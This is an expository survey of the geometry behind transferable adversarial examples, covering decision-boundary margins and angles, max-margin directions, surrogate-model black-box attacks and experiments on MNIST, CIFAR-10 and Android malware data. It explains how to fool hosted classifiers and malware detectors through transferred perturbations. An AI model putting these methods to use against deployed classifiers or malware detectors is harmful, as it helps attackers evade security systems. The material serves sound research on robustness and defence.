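# Shared adversarial subspaces and decision-boundary similarity: the geometry of why adversarial examples transfer

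## Decision boundaries, adversarial directions and transfer

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that an otherwise accurate classifier returns the wrong label. On images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Many adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning that an alteration computed on one classifier, the source model, also causes an error in another, the target model. The two models may differ in design and may share no training data.

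Transfer is a security problem because it lets attackers fool a system without seeing inside it. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call an attack white-box when the attacker has complete access to the model, and black-box when the attacker can only observe its outputs. An attacker with only black-box access can build their own model, run a white-box attack on it, and use the resulting examples against the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They trained a simple stand-in with 800 queries to each, and the hosted models misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively, of the adversarial examples computed on it.

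Researchers who study transfer geometrically treat inputs as points in a space and classifiers as ways of dividing that space into regions. They measure how close two models' decision boundaries are and how many directions from an input cross both.

### Boundaries, norms and budgets

An image of 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one per pixel. A classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and its decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total, $w \cdot x + b$. Its boundary is flat, and the vector of weights $w$ is the boundary's normal, meaning that $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary.

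Suppose classifier A takes two-dimensional inputs and outputs +1 whenever the first coordinate is positive, so its boundary is the vertical axis. Take the input (1, 1), whose correct label is +1. The shortest step that changes A's output is slightly more than 1 to the left. The distance from a correctly classified input to a linear classifier's boundary is that input's margin, here 1, and the classifier's margin on a dataset is the smallest such distance. A diagonal move down and to the left reaches the boundary only after a distance of about 1.41, and a move straight down never reaches it because the move is parallel to the boundary.

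*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) defines an adversarial direction as one in which moving a correctly classified input far enough changes the classifier's answer. The definition sets no limit on the distance, so for A at (1, 1) both the leftward and the diagonal directions qualify. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs an adversarial perturbation, which is a change that makes the classifier wrong without exceeding a maximum size, called the budget.

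A perturbation's size depends on the norm. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. The diagonal step (−1.1, −1.1) has an $L_2$ size of about 1.56 and an $L_\infty$ size of 1.1, so it exceeds a budget of 1.2 under $L_2$ but not under $L_\infty$. The gap widens with more coordinates. A change of 0.25 to each of 784 pixels has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.25 and an $L_2$ size of 7.

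### The datasets

Much of the evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each digit is a 28 by 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Experiments with only two classes often use just the 3s and 7s.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from images to Android malware, using the DREBIN dataset. The Drebin project released 5,560 malicious apps from 179 malware families, which the MobileSandbox project had collected between August 2010 and October 2012. DREBIN represents each app as about 500,000 ones and zeros, each recording whether the app has a given feature, such as a request for permission to send text messages. Tramèr and colleagues kept 1,000 of these features and used equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. A realistic attack on such data has to switch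 features fully on or off, because an app either requests a permission or doesn't.

CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph has 3,072 values.

### The fast gradient method

Training relies on a loss $J(x, y)$, a number that grows as the model's output for input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. Whoever trains the model adjusts its weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in a single step:

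$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel with a nonzero rate moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ and the step uses the whole $L_\infty$ budget. For an $L_2$ budget, the gradient divided by its length replaces the sign, which gives a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient.

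For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss is the most damaging change possible within the $L_\infty$ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of the same images after a step of $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Each pixel contributes little, but hundreds of pixels all shift $w \cdot x$ in the same direction. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$ and there are $n$ pixels, the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$.

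For a neural network the formula is only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the input moves. It still works well. At the same $\varepsilon$, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a deep network on 89.4% of MNIST test images. They took this as evidence that networks behave almost linearly around their inputs, but that inference looks too strong. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space splits into regions and the output is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its fast-gradient counterpart usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. So the gradient at the starting point is a good enough guide to the boundary, even though the network is usually not linear along the path.

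### How transfer came to light

Attacking through a surrogate model is older than the work on deep networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues described an attacker who cannot see the target or its training data. The attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate classifier and follows the surrogate's gradient. They applied this attack to the detection of malicious PDF files.

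People were surprised by how little two models needed to share for adversarial examples to transfer between them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that fooled the first network, then tested the altered image on the other two. They also enlarged each change without altering its direction.

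| Change to the test images (average size per pixel) | Error of the second network, same half of the data | Error of the third network, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network (0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged (0.1) | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Transfer jumps between the first two rows because the smallest possible perturbation stops just beyond the source model's boundary, so it doesn't fool a target whose boundary lies slightly further out. A larger perturbation in the same direction crosses both boundaries. Random noise of the same size has little effect, so transfer depends on the perturbation's direction. Transfer between two networks can also be stronger one way than the other. When Szegedy and colleagues computed the enlarged perturbations on the third network, these fooled the first on 27% of images, while those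 computed on the first fooled the third on 43%.

These figures are plain error rates, so they include the roughly 2% of images that the networks would have got wrong anyway. Tramèr and colleagues keep only the inputs that both models first classified correctly and on which the attack fools the source. Their transfer rate is the share of these that also fool the target. If both models label 950 of 1,000 images correctly, the attack fools the source on 900 of the 950, and 630 of those 900 also fool the target, the transfer rate is 630/900, or 70%. Their appendix confusingly calls this number the target's "accuracy", though a high value means that the target does badly. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the more common "fooling rate", which is the same ratio without the requirement that the target was right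 to begin with. Published rates are therefore only roughly comparable, and only at similar budgets.

Adversarial examples also transfer between different types of model. Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines (classifiers trained to separate classes by a large margin), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples computed on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests and has no gradient, so the attack cannot depend on the two models sharing a gradient. The neural network was the hardest target, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source model. Part of that spread comes from differences between the attacks, because the attack on trees made changes less than a tenth as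 large as those computed on the neural network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. In a later study of linear and nonlinear classifiers, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) traced differences in transfer to two main factors, the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the model the attacker uses to compute the examples.

### Pockets or regions

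Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but take up no length. This would explain why accurate models have adversarial examples near almost every input, even though such examples almost never occur by chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than small pockets at precise locations. They pointed out that pockets created by the quirks of one highly nonlinear model would explain transfer poorly, because there would be no reason for a second model to have them in the same places. If the loss is roughly linear, a step in any direction at an acute angle to the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough step causes an error. When they varied $\varepsilon$ along the fast-gradient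 direction, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers.

Random noise gives an independent test of whether adversarial images lie in tiny pockets, since even slight noise should push a point out of one. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added noise to adversarial images for two MNIST classifiers and one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Moving the images entirely out of the adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had put them there, although the original images were even more stable. The test is limited, however, because in hundreds of dimensions nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one that leads back across the boundary.

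In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary lies close to each image. They then measured the distance to the boundary in random mixtures of those directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

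Wide regions make transfer likely if the target's boundary is a slightly displaced copy of the source's. An adversarial example deep inside a wide region stays on the wrong side after the displacement, while one in a narrow pocket probably does not. Showing that the displacement is small requires comparing models, because experiments on one model at a time, such as the noise tests and the CIFAR-10 measurements, cannot measure it.

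### The hypothesis, and what it leaves open

Tramèr and colleagues tested the strongest version of the idea, which is that if two models both make few errors on a task and both have low robustness to adversarial examples, then adversarial examples computed on one will transfer to the other. They call this hypothesis pessimistic because it would mean that no defence could stop transferred attacks without also making the model robust to attackers who know everything about it. Their evidence is mixed. Two digit classifiers shared about 25 orthogonal adversarial directions on an average input, but on a dataset altered for the test, adversarial examples did not transfer between models that were accurate but not robust.

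The hypothesis concerns transfer, which is different from the existence of a shared perturbation. A shared perturbation is any perturbation within the budget that fools both models, however it is found. We can show the difference by extending the two-dimensional example. Classifier A uses only the first coordinate, and we add a classifier B that outputs +1 whenever the second coordinate is positive. If the positive inputs cluster tightly around (1, 1) and the negative ones around (−1, −1), both classifiers are perfectly accurate. A fast-gradient step computed on A moves (1, 1) left, and one computed on B moves it down, so neither step changes the other classifier's output, however long it is. Charles and colleagues draw a similar pair of lines to show that adversarial directions need not transfer.

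Yet the diagonal step (−1.1, −1.1) fools both. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 1.2 it is a shared perturbation, although neither attack transfers. Under an $L_2$ budget of 1.2 each classifier still has adversarial perturbations, but none is shared, because fooling both takes a step longer than 1.41. Successful transfer proves that a shared perturbation exists, since the transferred perturbation is one, but failed transfer doesn't show whether one exists. An attacker who knows only A has no reason to choose the diagonal over the shorter step to the left.

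A and B are artificial because each ignores a perfectly informative coordinate. Ordinary training on these two clusters would tend to use both coordinates and produce two boundaries that are close together. The same seems to happen on real digits. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regressions, trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s, that ended up with similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples.

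## Transfer between two linear classifiers

Two linear classifiers with similar weights have normals that point in almost the same direction. The two margins and the angle between the normals determine whether an attack transfers at a given input, so we can calculate transfer exactly for linear models.

### When an attack on one model fools the other

Suppose two linear classifiers both correctly label an input $x$ as +1. Dividing a classifier's weights and constant by the length of its weight vector doesn't change its predictions, so we can assume that both normals, $w_1$ and $w_2$, have length 1. Each classifier's output $w \cdot x + b$ is then the distance from $x$ to its boundary. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be these distances, or margins, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the normals, so that $w_1 \cdot w_2 = \cos\theta$.

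The shortest $L_2$ attack on the first model moves $x$ straight towards the first boundary, in the direction $-w_1$. A step of length $c$ lowers the first model's output by $c$ and the second model's output by $c\cos\theta$. If $\theta$ is below 90°, both outputs turn negative when

$$c > m_1 \quad \text{and} \quad c > \frac{m_2}{\cos\theta}.$$

If both margins are 1 and the angle is 30°, the attack needs a length of just over 1.15 to transfer, 15% more than it needs to fool the first model. At 80° it needs 5.76. At 90° the step runs parallel to the second boundary and never reaches it, as happened with classifiers A and B. At larger angles the step moves the input away from the second boundary, making the second model's correct answer more secure.

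Under this rule, transfer can also be easier in one direction than in the other, because the angle is the same both ways but the input can be closer to one boundary than to the other. Suppose the angle is 60° and the margins are 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. An attack computed on the first model fools both at any length above 1, because $0.5/\cos 60°$ is also 1. An attack computed on the second model fools that model at lengths above 0.5 but fools the first only above 2.

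Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a version of the rule for whole datasets. They study sets of almost equally accurate models and ask whether someone whose model is attacked could switch to another. For linear models without a constant term, an $L_2$ attack of size $\eta$ on the best model lowers the score $y\,(w \cdot x)$ of any other model by $\eta \lVert w \rVert \cos\theta$ at every point, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' normals. Switching therefore helps more when this angle is larger. A replacement whose boundary is a shifted, parallel copy of the original has an angle of zero and probably offers little protection.

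Experiments on real classifiers suggest that the same two quantities matter. Demontis and colleagues compared source and target models on the MNIST 8s and 9s and found that the higher the cosine between two models' gradients, the more similar the perturbations computed on them. They describe the cosine as only a relative measure of transfer, because the size of the target's gradient also matters. We can see why in the linear case, where, before any rescaling, the gradient of the output is the weight vector and the margin is the output divided by that vector's length. For a given output, a larger gradient therefore means a closer boundary and a smaller $m_2$.

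The angle is less decisive under an $L_\infty$ budget. The strongest attack on the first model is then the fast gradient step, which lowers the second model's output by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i w_{2,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{1,i}).$$

Only the signs of the first model's weights enter this sum, so a tiny weight counts as much as a large one. If $w_1$ is proportional to (1, 0.01) and $w_2$ is (0.6, −0.8), the angle between them is about 54° and the $L_2$ attack transfers once it is long enough. The $L_\infty$ attack lowers both coordinates by $\varepsilon$, which raises the second model's output by $0.2\varepsilon$, so it never transfers.

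### The smallest shared perturbation

An attacker who knows both models doesn't have to follow either normal. The problem is then to find the shortest step that lowers the first output by at least $m_1$ and the second by at least $m_2$. Any movement perpendicular to both normals is wasted, so the shortest step lies in the plane that contains them. We can choose coordinates in that plane so that $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. If both constraints bind, meaning that the shortest step only just satisfies each of them, the step's first coordinate has size $m_1$ and its second has size $(m_2 - m_1\cos\theta)/\sin\theta$. By Pythagoras, the length is

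$$\frac{\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2 - 2 m_1 m_2 \cos\theta}}{\sin\theta}.$$

This step ends exactly where the two boundaries cross, so a perturbation must go slightly further to fool both models. The formula applies when each margin is at least $\cos\theta$ times the other. Otherwise, the shortest attack on the model with the larger margin already crosses the other boundary, and no shorter perturbation can fool both.

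When the two classifiers have equal margins, the shortest shared perturbation bisects the angle $\theta$ between their normals. If both margins are 1, its length is $1/\cos(\theta/2)$.

| Angle between the normals | Length at which the first model's attack transfers | Length of the smallest shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| 80° | 5.76 | 1.31 |
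| 90° | never | 1.41 |
| 120° | never | 2.00 |
| 170° | never | 11.47 |

When the normals are 80° apart, an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 2 could fool both models with a single perturbation, but one computed against the first model alone would not fool the second. Shared perturbations need a large norm only when the normals point in nearly opposite directions.

High-dimensional inputs greatly widen this gap. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If two models had random normals and equal margins, an attack just long enough to fool one would typically have to be about 28 times longer to fool the other, and half the time it would fail at any length. Yet the smallest perturbation that fools both would be only about 40% longer than the smallest that fools one. The existence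 of a short shared perturbation is therefore almost no evidence that two linear models resemble each other, while transfer at a small perturbation size is much better evidence.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, extend the calculation to any number of linear classifiers. They look for the shortest change $v$ for which every classifier gives a chosen wrong answer at $x + v$. This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared length subject to linear inequalities, and computers solve it efficiently. If the allowed length of $v$ is too small to fool all the classifiers, the attacker has to choose which ones to fool. Perdomo and Singer prove that this choice is NP-hard when the number of classifiers is large, so probably no method solves it efficiently in every case.

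Perdomo and Singer also showed the difference between transfer and shared perturbations on real digits. They trained five linear support vector machines to tell 0s from 1s, first setting a random 75% of the pixels to zero for each model. The models therefore relied on mostly different pixels, though each was still more than 97% accurate. They then used an $L_2$ budget of 2.3 to attack 100 images that all five models had labelled correctly.

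| Attack | Average accuracy of the five models | Images on which at least one model stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack computed on a single model | 80% | 100% |
| Attack on the average of the five models | 33.8% | 65% |
| Single perturbation that fools as many models as possible | 12.8% | 34% |

An average accuracy of 80% is what we would expect if an attack fooled only one of the five models, the one it was meant for. Yet for 66 of the 100 images, one perturbation within the same budget fooled all five. Increasing the budget didn't make the attacks transfer. In a version with the digits 0, 1 and 2, Perdomo and Singer raised the budget to 40, more than the distance between an all-black and an all-white image (28). At least one model still gave the right answer on 99% of images.

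A budget above the largest margin is not always enough to fool every model, although Perdomo and Singer assumed it was when they chose their budgets. For two classifiers with margins of 1 and an angle of 80°, a budget of 1.2 is larger than both margins, but no perturbation shorter than 1.31 fools both models.

### A direction that works against every separator

So far the angle between the two normals could be anything. But two models trained on the same data can't differ this freely, because both have to put the same points on the same sides. Charles and colleagues consider a dataset that some linear classifier classifies perfectly, and call every such classifier a separator. The separator with the largest margin on the dataset has unit normal $w^*$, called the max-margin direction, and margin $\gamma^*$. Charles and colleagues prove that $w^*$ gives an adversarial direction for every separator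 at every point in the dataset, with positive points moving along $-w^*$ and negative points along $w^*$.

The proof uses a standard fact about support vector machines. The max-margin direction is a weighted sum of the data points $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0.$$

Now take any separator, with unit normal $w$ and constant $b$. Its inner product with $w^*$ is

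$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) > 0.$$

We can insert $b$ in the second step because $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$ makes its total contribution zero. A separator's output has the same sign as the label at every point, so no term is negative. The weights $\alpha_i$ are not all zero, so the result is positive and the angle between $w$ and $w^*$ is less than 90°. A step of length $c$ along the max-margin direction, towards the other class, moves the separator's output towards the wrong sign by $c\,(w \cdot w^*)$, and a long enough step changes the predicted class.

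The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points, which in two dimensions is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, explain that the max-margin direction runs between the nearest points of the two classes' hulls. Every separator has one hull on each side of its boundary, so a straight line from one hull to the other must cross it.

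The same argument applies to any other line between the two classes' convex hulls. For example, moving an input far enough along the line between the average positive point and the average negative point also fools every separator. The max-margin direction stands out because we can say how well it lines up with each separator.

Let $p$ and $n$ be the nearest points of the positive and negative hulls. They lie $2\gamma^*$ apart, so $p - n = 2\gamma^* w^*$. Now take a separator whose margin on the dataset is $\gamma_h$. Its output is at least $\gamma_h$ at every positive data point and therefore also at $p$, which is a weighted average of such points. In the same way, its output at $n$ is at most $-\gamma_h$. Subtracting the second output from the first gives $2\gamma^*\,(w \cdot w^*) \ge 2\gamma_h$, or

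$$\cos\angle(w, w^*) \ge \frac{\gamma_h}{\gamma^*}.$$

A separator with a large margin has a normal close to the max-margin direction. If its margin is half the largest possible, the angle between them is at most 60°. Charles and colleagues show that, at a point whose margin under the separator is $m$, any step longer than $m/(\gamma_h \sum_i \alpha_i)$ along the max-margin direction changes the predicted class. Carmichael and Marron give a formula for the margin that implies $\sum_i \alpha_i = 1/\gamma^*$ when $w^*$ has length 1, so this step length is $m\gamma^*/\gamma_h$. The shortest attack, along the separator's own normal, has length $m$. For a separator with half the largest margin, an attack along the max-margin direction therefore needs to be at most twice as long as the shortest one.

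The bound also implies that ordinary transfer is possible in principle when both separators have margins above 71% of the largest possible. Each normal is then within 45° of $w^*$, so the two normals are less than 90° apart, and an attack along either one fools the other model if it goes far enough. Classifiers A and B are exactly on the borderline. If we shrink their clusters to the single points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the largest possible margin is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and the max-margin direction is the diagonal. A and B each have a margin of 1, which is 71% of 1.41, and their normals are exactly 90° apart.

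An attacker could compute the max-margin direction from the training data without access to either model. A perturbation along that direction can therefore cause both models to misclassify, even when an attack computed from either model fails to transfer to the other.

### How long the step has to be

The distance moved along an adversarial direction can be arbitrarily large, so the theorem leaves open whether a step of reasonable size is enough. Charles and colleagues incorrectly remark that, for any separable dataset, a single step length along the max-margin direction fools every separator at every point. If true, this would largely answer the question. The remark also appears in the version they published in 2019.

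They prove only that if we move every point towards the other class by more than $\gamma^*$ along the max-margin direction, each separator misclassifies at least one point. At a distance of $\gamma^*$, the nearest points of the two classes' convex hulls meet. Beyond that they have swapped sides, so a classifier that separated the original points can't classify all the moved ones correctly. But which point it gets wrong depends on the separator, and the other points may have to move much further before they are misclassified.

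Three points in the plane are enough to refute the stronger remark. Let the positive points be $(1, 0)$ and $(1, L)$, where $L$ is any positive number, and let the negative point be $(-1, 0)$. The max-margin boundary is the vertical axis, so $w^* = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma^* = 1$. Now take a boundary through the origin whose normal is at an angle $\varphi$ to the horizontal, with $\varphi$ between 0° and 90°. This classifier's output at a point $(a, b)$ is $a\cos\varphi + b\sin\varphi$, so it labels all three points correctly. Moving $(1, L)$ to the left by $c$ changes its output to

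$$(1 - c)\cos\varphi + L\sin\varphi,$$

which is negative only when $c > 1 + L\tan\varphi$. With $L = 10$, the step has to exceed 57.7 when $\varphi$ is 80° and about 574 when $\varphi$ is 89°. As $\varphi$ approaches 90° the required step grows without limit, so no single length works for every separator. The point $(1, 0)$, by contrast, changes sides after a step just longer than 1 whatever the angle.

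The same example shows that the cosine bound cannot be improved, because the tilted separator's margin on the three points equals $\cos\varphi$, the cosine of its angle to $w^*$.

We can repair the remark by considering only separators with a margin of at least $\gamma_{\min}$. Let $D$ be the greatest distance between two points with opposite labels. A straight line from any point to a point of the other class crosses the boundary, so every point's margin is less than $D$. A step of $D\gamma^*/\gamma_{\min}$ is therefore long enough for all of these separators and all points. This step length is constant but not small. Even if every separator had at least half the largest margin, the guaranteed step would be up to twice the greatest distance between the classes. An attacker with a limited perturbation budget would have to rely on points much closer to the boundaries.

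### Models trained on different data

In practice, two models often have different training sets, and neither gets every training point right. Charles and colleagues deal with both complications in their Theorem 7. They draw two training sets of $n$ points each, independently and from the same distribution, and obtain one linear classifier from each. For simplicity, the classifiers have no constant. Their weight vectors keep their original length here, because the size of the output now matters. The training method can be anything, provided that four conditions hold:

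- No input vector is longer than $R$.
- Neither weight vector is longer than $B$.
- Each classifier is both correct and confident on at least a share $1 - \rho$ of its own training set, where confident means that $y\,(w \cdot x) \ge 1$.
- The two training runs are independent, so one classifier's successes carry no information about the other's.

Then, with probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, there is a set $S$ of training points whose max-margin direction is adversarial for both classifiers at every point in $S$. From each of the two training sets, $S$ contains at least

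$$(1 - 2\rho)\,n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n \ln n}$$

points. A confidently classified point lies at least $1/B$ from the boundary, so the product $BR$ compares the longest permitted input with that distance.

If $n$ is 10,000, $\rho$ is 0.05 and $BR$ is 10, the three terms are 9,000, 2,000 and about 1,214, and the bound guarantees about 5,786 points from each training set. The guarantee depends heavily on the amount of data. With 1,000 points per set and the same $\rho$ and $BR$, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. With 100,000, it guarantees about 79,400 points, or 79% of each set, and the share approaches 90% as $n$ grows. A larger $BR$ also weakens the guarantee, which disappears at 10,000 points once $BR$ passes about 39.

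The proof first uses a statistical argument to show that each classifier gets most of the other's training set right. By a standard result in learning theory, a linear classifier with bounded weights that does well on enough training data also does well on new data from the same distribution, and each classifier's training set is new data for the other. Charles and colleagues then discard every point that either classifier gets wrong and call the rest $S$. Both classifiers separate $S$, so the earlier geometric theorem applies to it.

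The statistics are needed only to show that $S$ is large. Once two linear classifiers agree with the labels on a set of points from both classes, the geometry of the hulls guarantees a common adversarial direction, however the classifiers came to agree. This isn't a theorem about transfer, because $S$ depends on both classifiers, and an attacker who has only the source model can't compute the exact max-margin direction of $S$. The step size is also unbounded. $S$ includes points that a classifier barely gets right, and these can make the margin $\gamma_h$ very small and the step $m\gamma^*/\gamma_h$ very large for other points.

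Charles and colleagues extend both theorems to more than two classes. Their multi-class classifier gives each class $k$ its own weight vector $w_k$ and constant, and outputs the class with the highest score. If it labels every point of classes $k$ and $l$ correctly, $w_k - w_l$ is the normal of a hyperplane that separates the two classes. The two-class theorem then gives a single direction along which movement eventually brings the score of class $k$ below that of class $l$ for every accurate classifier. An input from class $k$ is then misclassified, though not necessarily as $l$, because the same movement can raise a third class's score even faster.

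For independent training sets, $n$ counts only the points with labels $k$ or $l$ in each set, and confidence means that the two scores differ by more than 1. The middle term of the bound doubles to $4BR\sqrt{n}$, because the difference of two vectors of length at most $B$ can have length $2B$. With the same numbers as before, the guarantee falls from 5,786 points to 3,786. The guarantee is also slightly weaker because the direction is adversarial for a classifier only at the points in $S$ that it labels correctly.

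### The test on handwritten digits

Charles and colleagues also measured how often perturbations transfer between models trained on MNIST. They trained 50 linear support vector machines and 50 neural networks of the same design to recognise all ten digits, each on its own random selection of 10,000 training images. They then attacked every model on 1,000 random test images at each of 40 $L_\infty$ budgets, from 0.01 to 0.40. Their attack, projected gradient ascent, repeats the fast gradient method, taking 40 small steps that increase the loss. Whenever a step leaves the budget, the attack moves the image back to the nearest point within it.

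For each budget, this produced 50,000 adversarial examples from support vector machines and 50,000 from neural networks. Charles and colleagues added 50,000 random perturbations for comparison and measured every model's accuracy on all three groups.

| Perturbation | Effect on support vector machines | Effect on neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on support vector machines | Strongest of the three; often fools them | Only slightly stronger than random noise |
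| Computed on neural networks | Weaker than the row above, but much stronger than random noise | Strongest of the three; often fools them |
| Random | Small | Small |

Charles and colleagues present the transfer between support vector machines as support for their theorem on independently trained models. The result does support the theorem's conclusion, but the experiment tests something the theorem doesn't predict. The attacks followed the gradients of individual models rather than the max-margin direction of a common set of points, and they had to stay within a budget. The theorem would still hold if none of them had transferred. The result is more informative about the trained models. Attacks on one support vector machine could hardly work so well on the others unless their weights were similar, so ordinary training on MNIST seems to produce linear models that are much more similar than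 the theorems require.

The training sets were also less independent than the theorem assumes. Two random selections of 10,000 images from the 60,000 available share about 1,667 images, which probably makes the models somewhat more alike than fully separate training sets would. The results are average accuracies, not transfer rates as Tramèr and colleagues define them, and they include each model's own adversarial examples, which make up one fiftieth of its group.

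The most striking result is that neural networks' adversarial examples fooled support vector machines fairly well, while those computed on support vector machines hardly affected the networks. Charles and colleagues connect this to their proof that a max-margin direction need not be adversarial for a simple neural network. Another possible reason, suggested by the rule for two linear classifiers, is that the networks' boundaries lie further from the images, so an attack could point in a useful direction but be too small to cross the boundary. Average accuracies cannot separate these two explanations, because the network's answer stays the same whether a perturbation points the wrong way or is too small.

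## From linear to nonlinear classifiers

The max-margin direction fools every linear separator at every data point because linear boundaries are flat. A neural network's boundary can bend, so a direction that moves one input out of its class may never move another across the boundary. But directions that an attacker can compute from the data also fool some nonlinear models.

### The class-mean shift

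The simplest such direction joins the average inputs of the two classes. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be these averages, and let $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which is half the step from the negative average to the positive one. The class-mean shift of size $\varepsilon$ adds

$$r = -\varepsilon\, y\, \frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

to an input with label $y$, so each class moves towards the other. An attacker needs only enough data to estimate the two averages.

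We can also treat the class-mean shift as an attack on a nearest-mean classifier, a source model that assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, so the shift is the shortest $L_2$ attack on it. If the shift also fools another classifier, the attack has transferred from the nearest-mean classifier.

For a linear target with output $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the product $y f(x)$ is positive whenever the answer is correct. Giving the two classes equal weight, the average of $y f(x)$ is exactly $w \cdot \delta$, because the constant $b$ cancels. After the shift, the average becomes

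$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right) w \cdot \delta.$$

At $\varepsilon = \lVert\delta\rVert$, the two class averages meet at their midpoint and the expression is zero for every linear classifier. If $w \cdot \delta$ is positive, a slightly larger shift makes the expression negative, so the classifier misclassifies some inputs. Every perfectly accurate linear classifier meets this condition, because its $w \cdot \delta$ is an average of positive numbers.

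### Linear rules on features

Many nonlinear classifiers are linear in their last step. They have the form $f(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$, where the feature map $\varphi$ turns the input into a list of numbers called features. In a quadratic classifier, $\varphi(x)$ lists the products of pairs of pixels. In a feed-forward neural network, $\varphi$ is everything before the last layer. The decision boundary is flat in feature space but usually curved in input space.

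We can therefore repeat the calculation with features in place of pixels. Let $\delta_\varphi$ be half the difference between the two classes' average features. The average of $y f(x)$ is now $w \cdot \delta_\varphi$, and Tramèr and colleagues measure how well the last layer lines up with the class means by

$$\Delta = \frac{w \cdot \delta_\varphi}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta_\varphi\rVert}.$$

$\Delta$ is the cosine of an angle, though Tramèr and colleagues call it an angle. It is positive for any model that gets every input right. A less accurate model can have a negative $\Delta$ only if its outputs on the inputs it gets wrong are large enough to outweigh its outputs on those it gets right. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, every linear or quadratic model they found without a positive $\Delta$ had low accuracy.

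Long training may push $\Delta$ much higher. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes an observation by Papyan and colleagues that a deep network's features for each class eventually gather around their average, and the last layer comes to act like a nearest-mean classifier on those features. With two classes, this would mean $\Delta = 1$. How the last layer learns may partly explain this. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) shows that gradient descent aligns each class's last-layer weights with that class's features if the features have already collapsed into evenly spaced points, one per class, and the last layer starts from small random weights.

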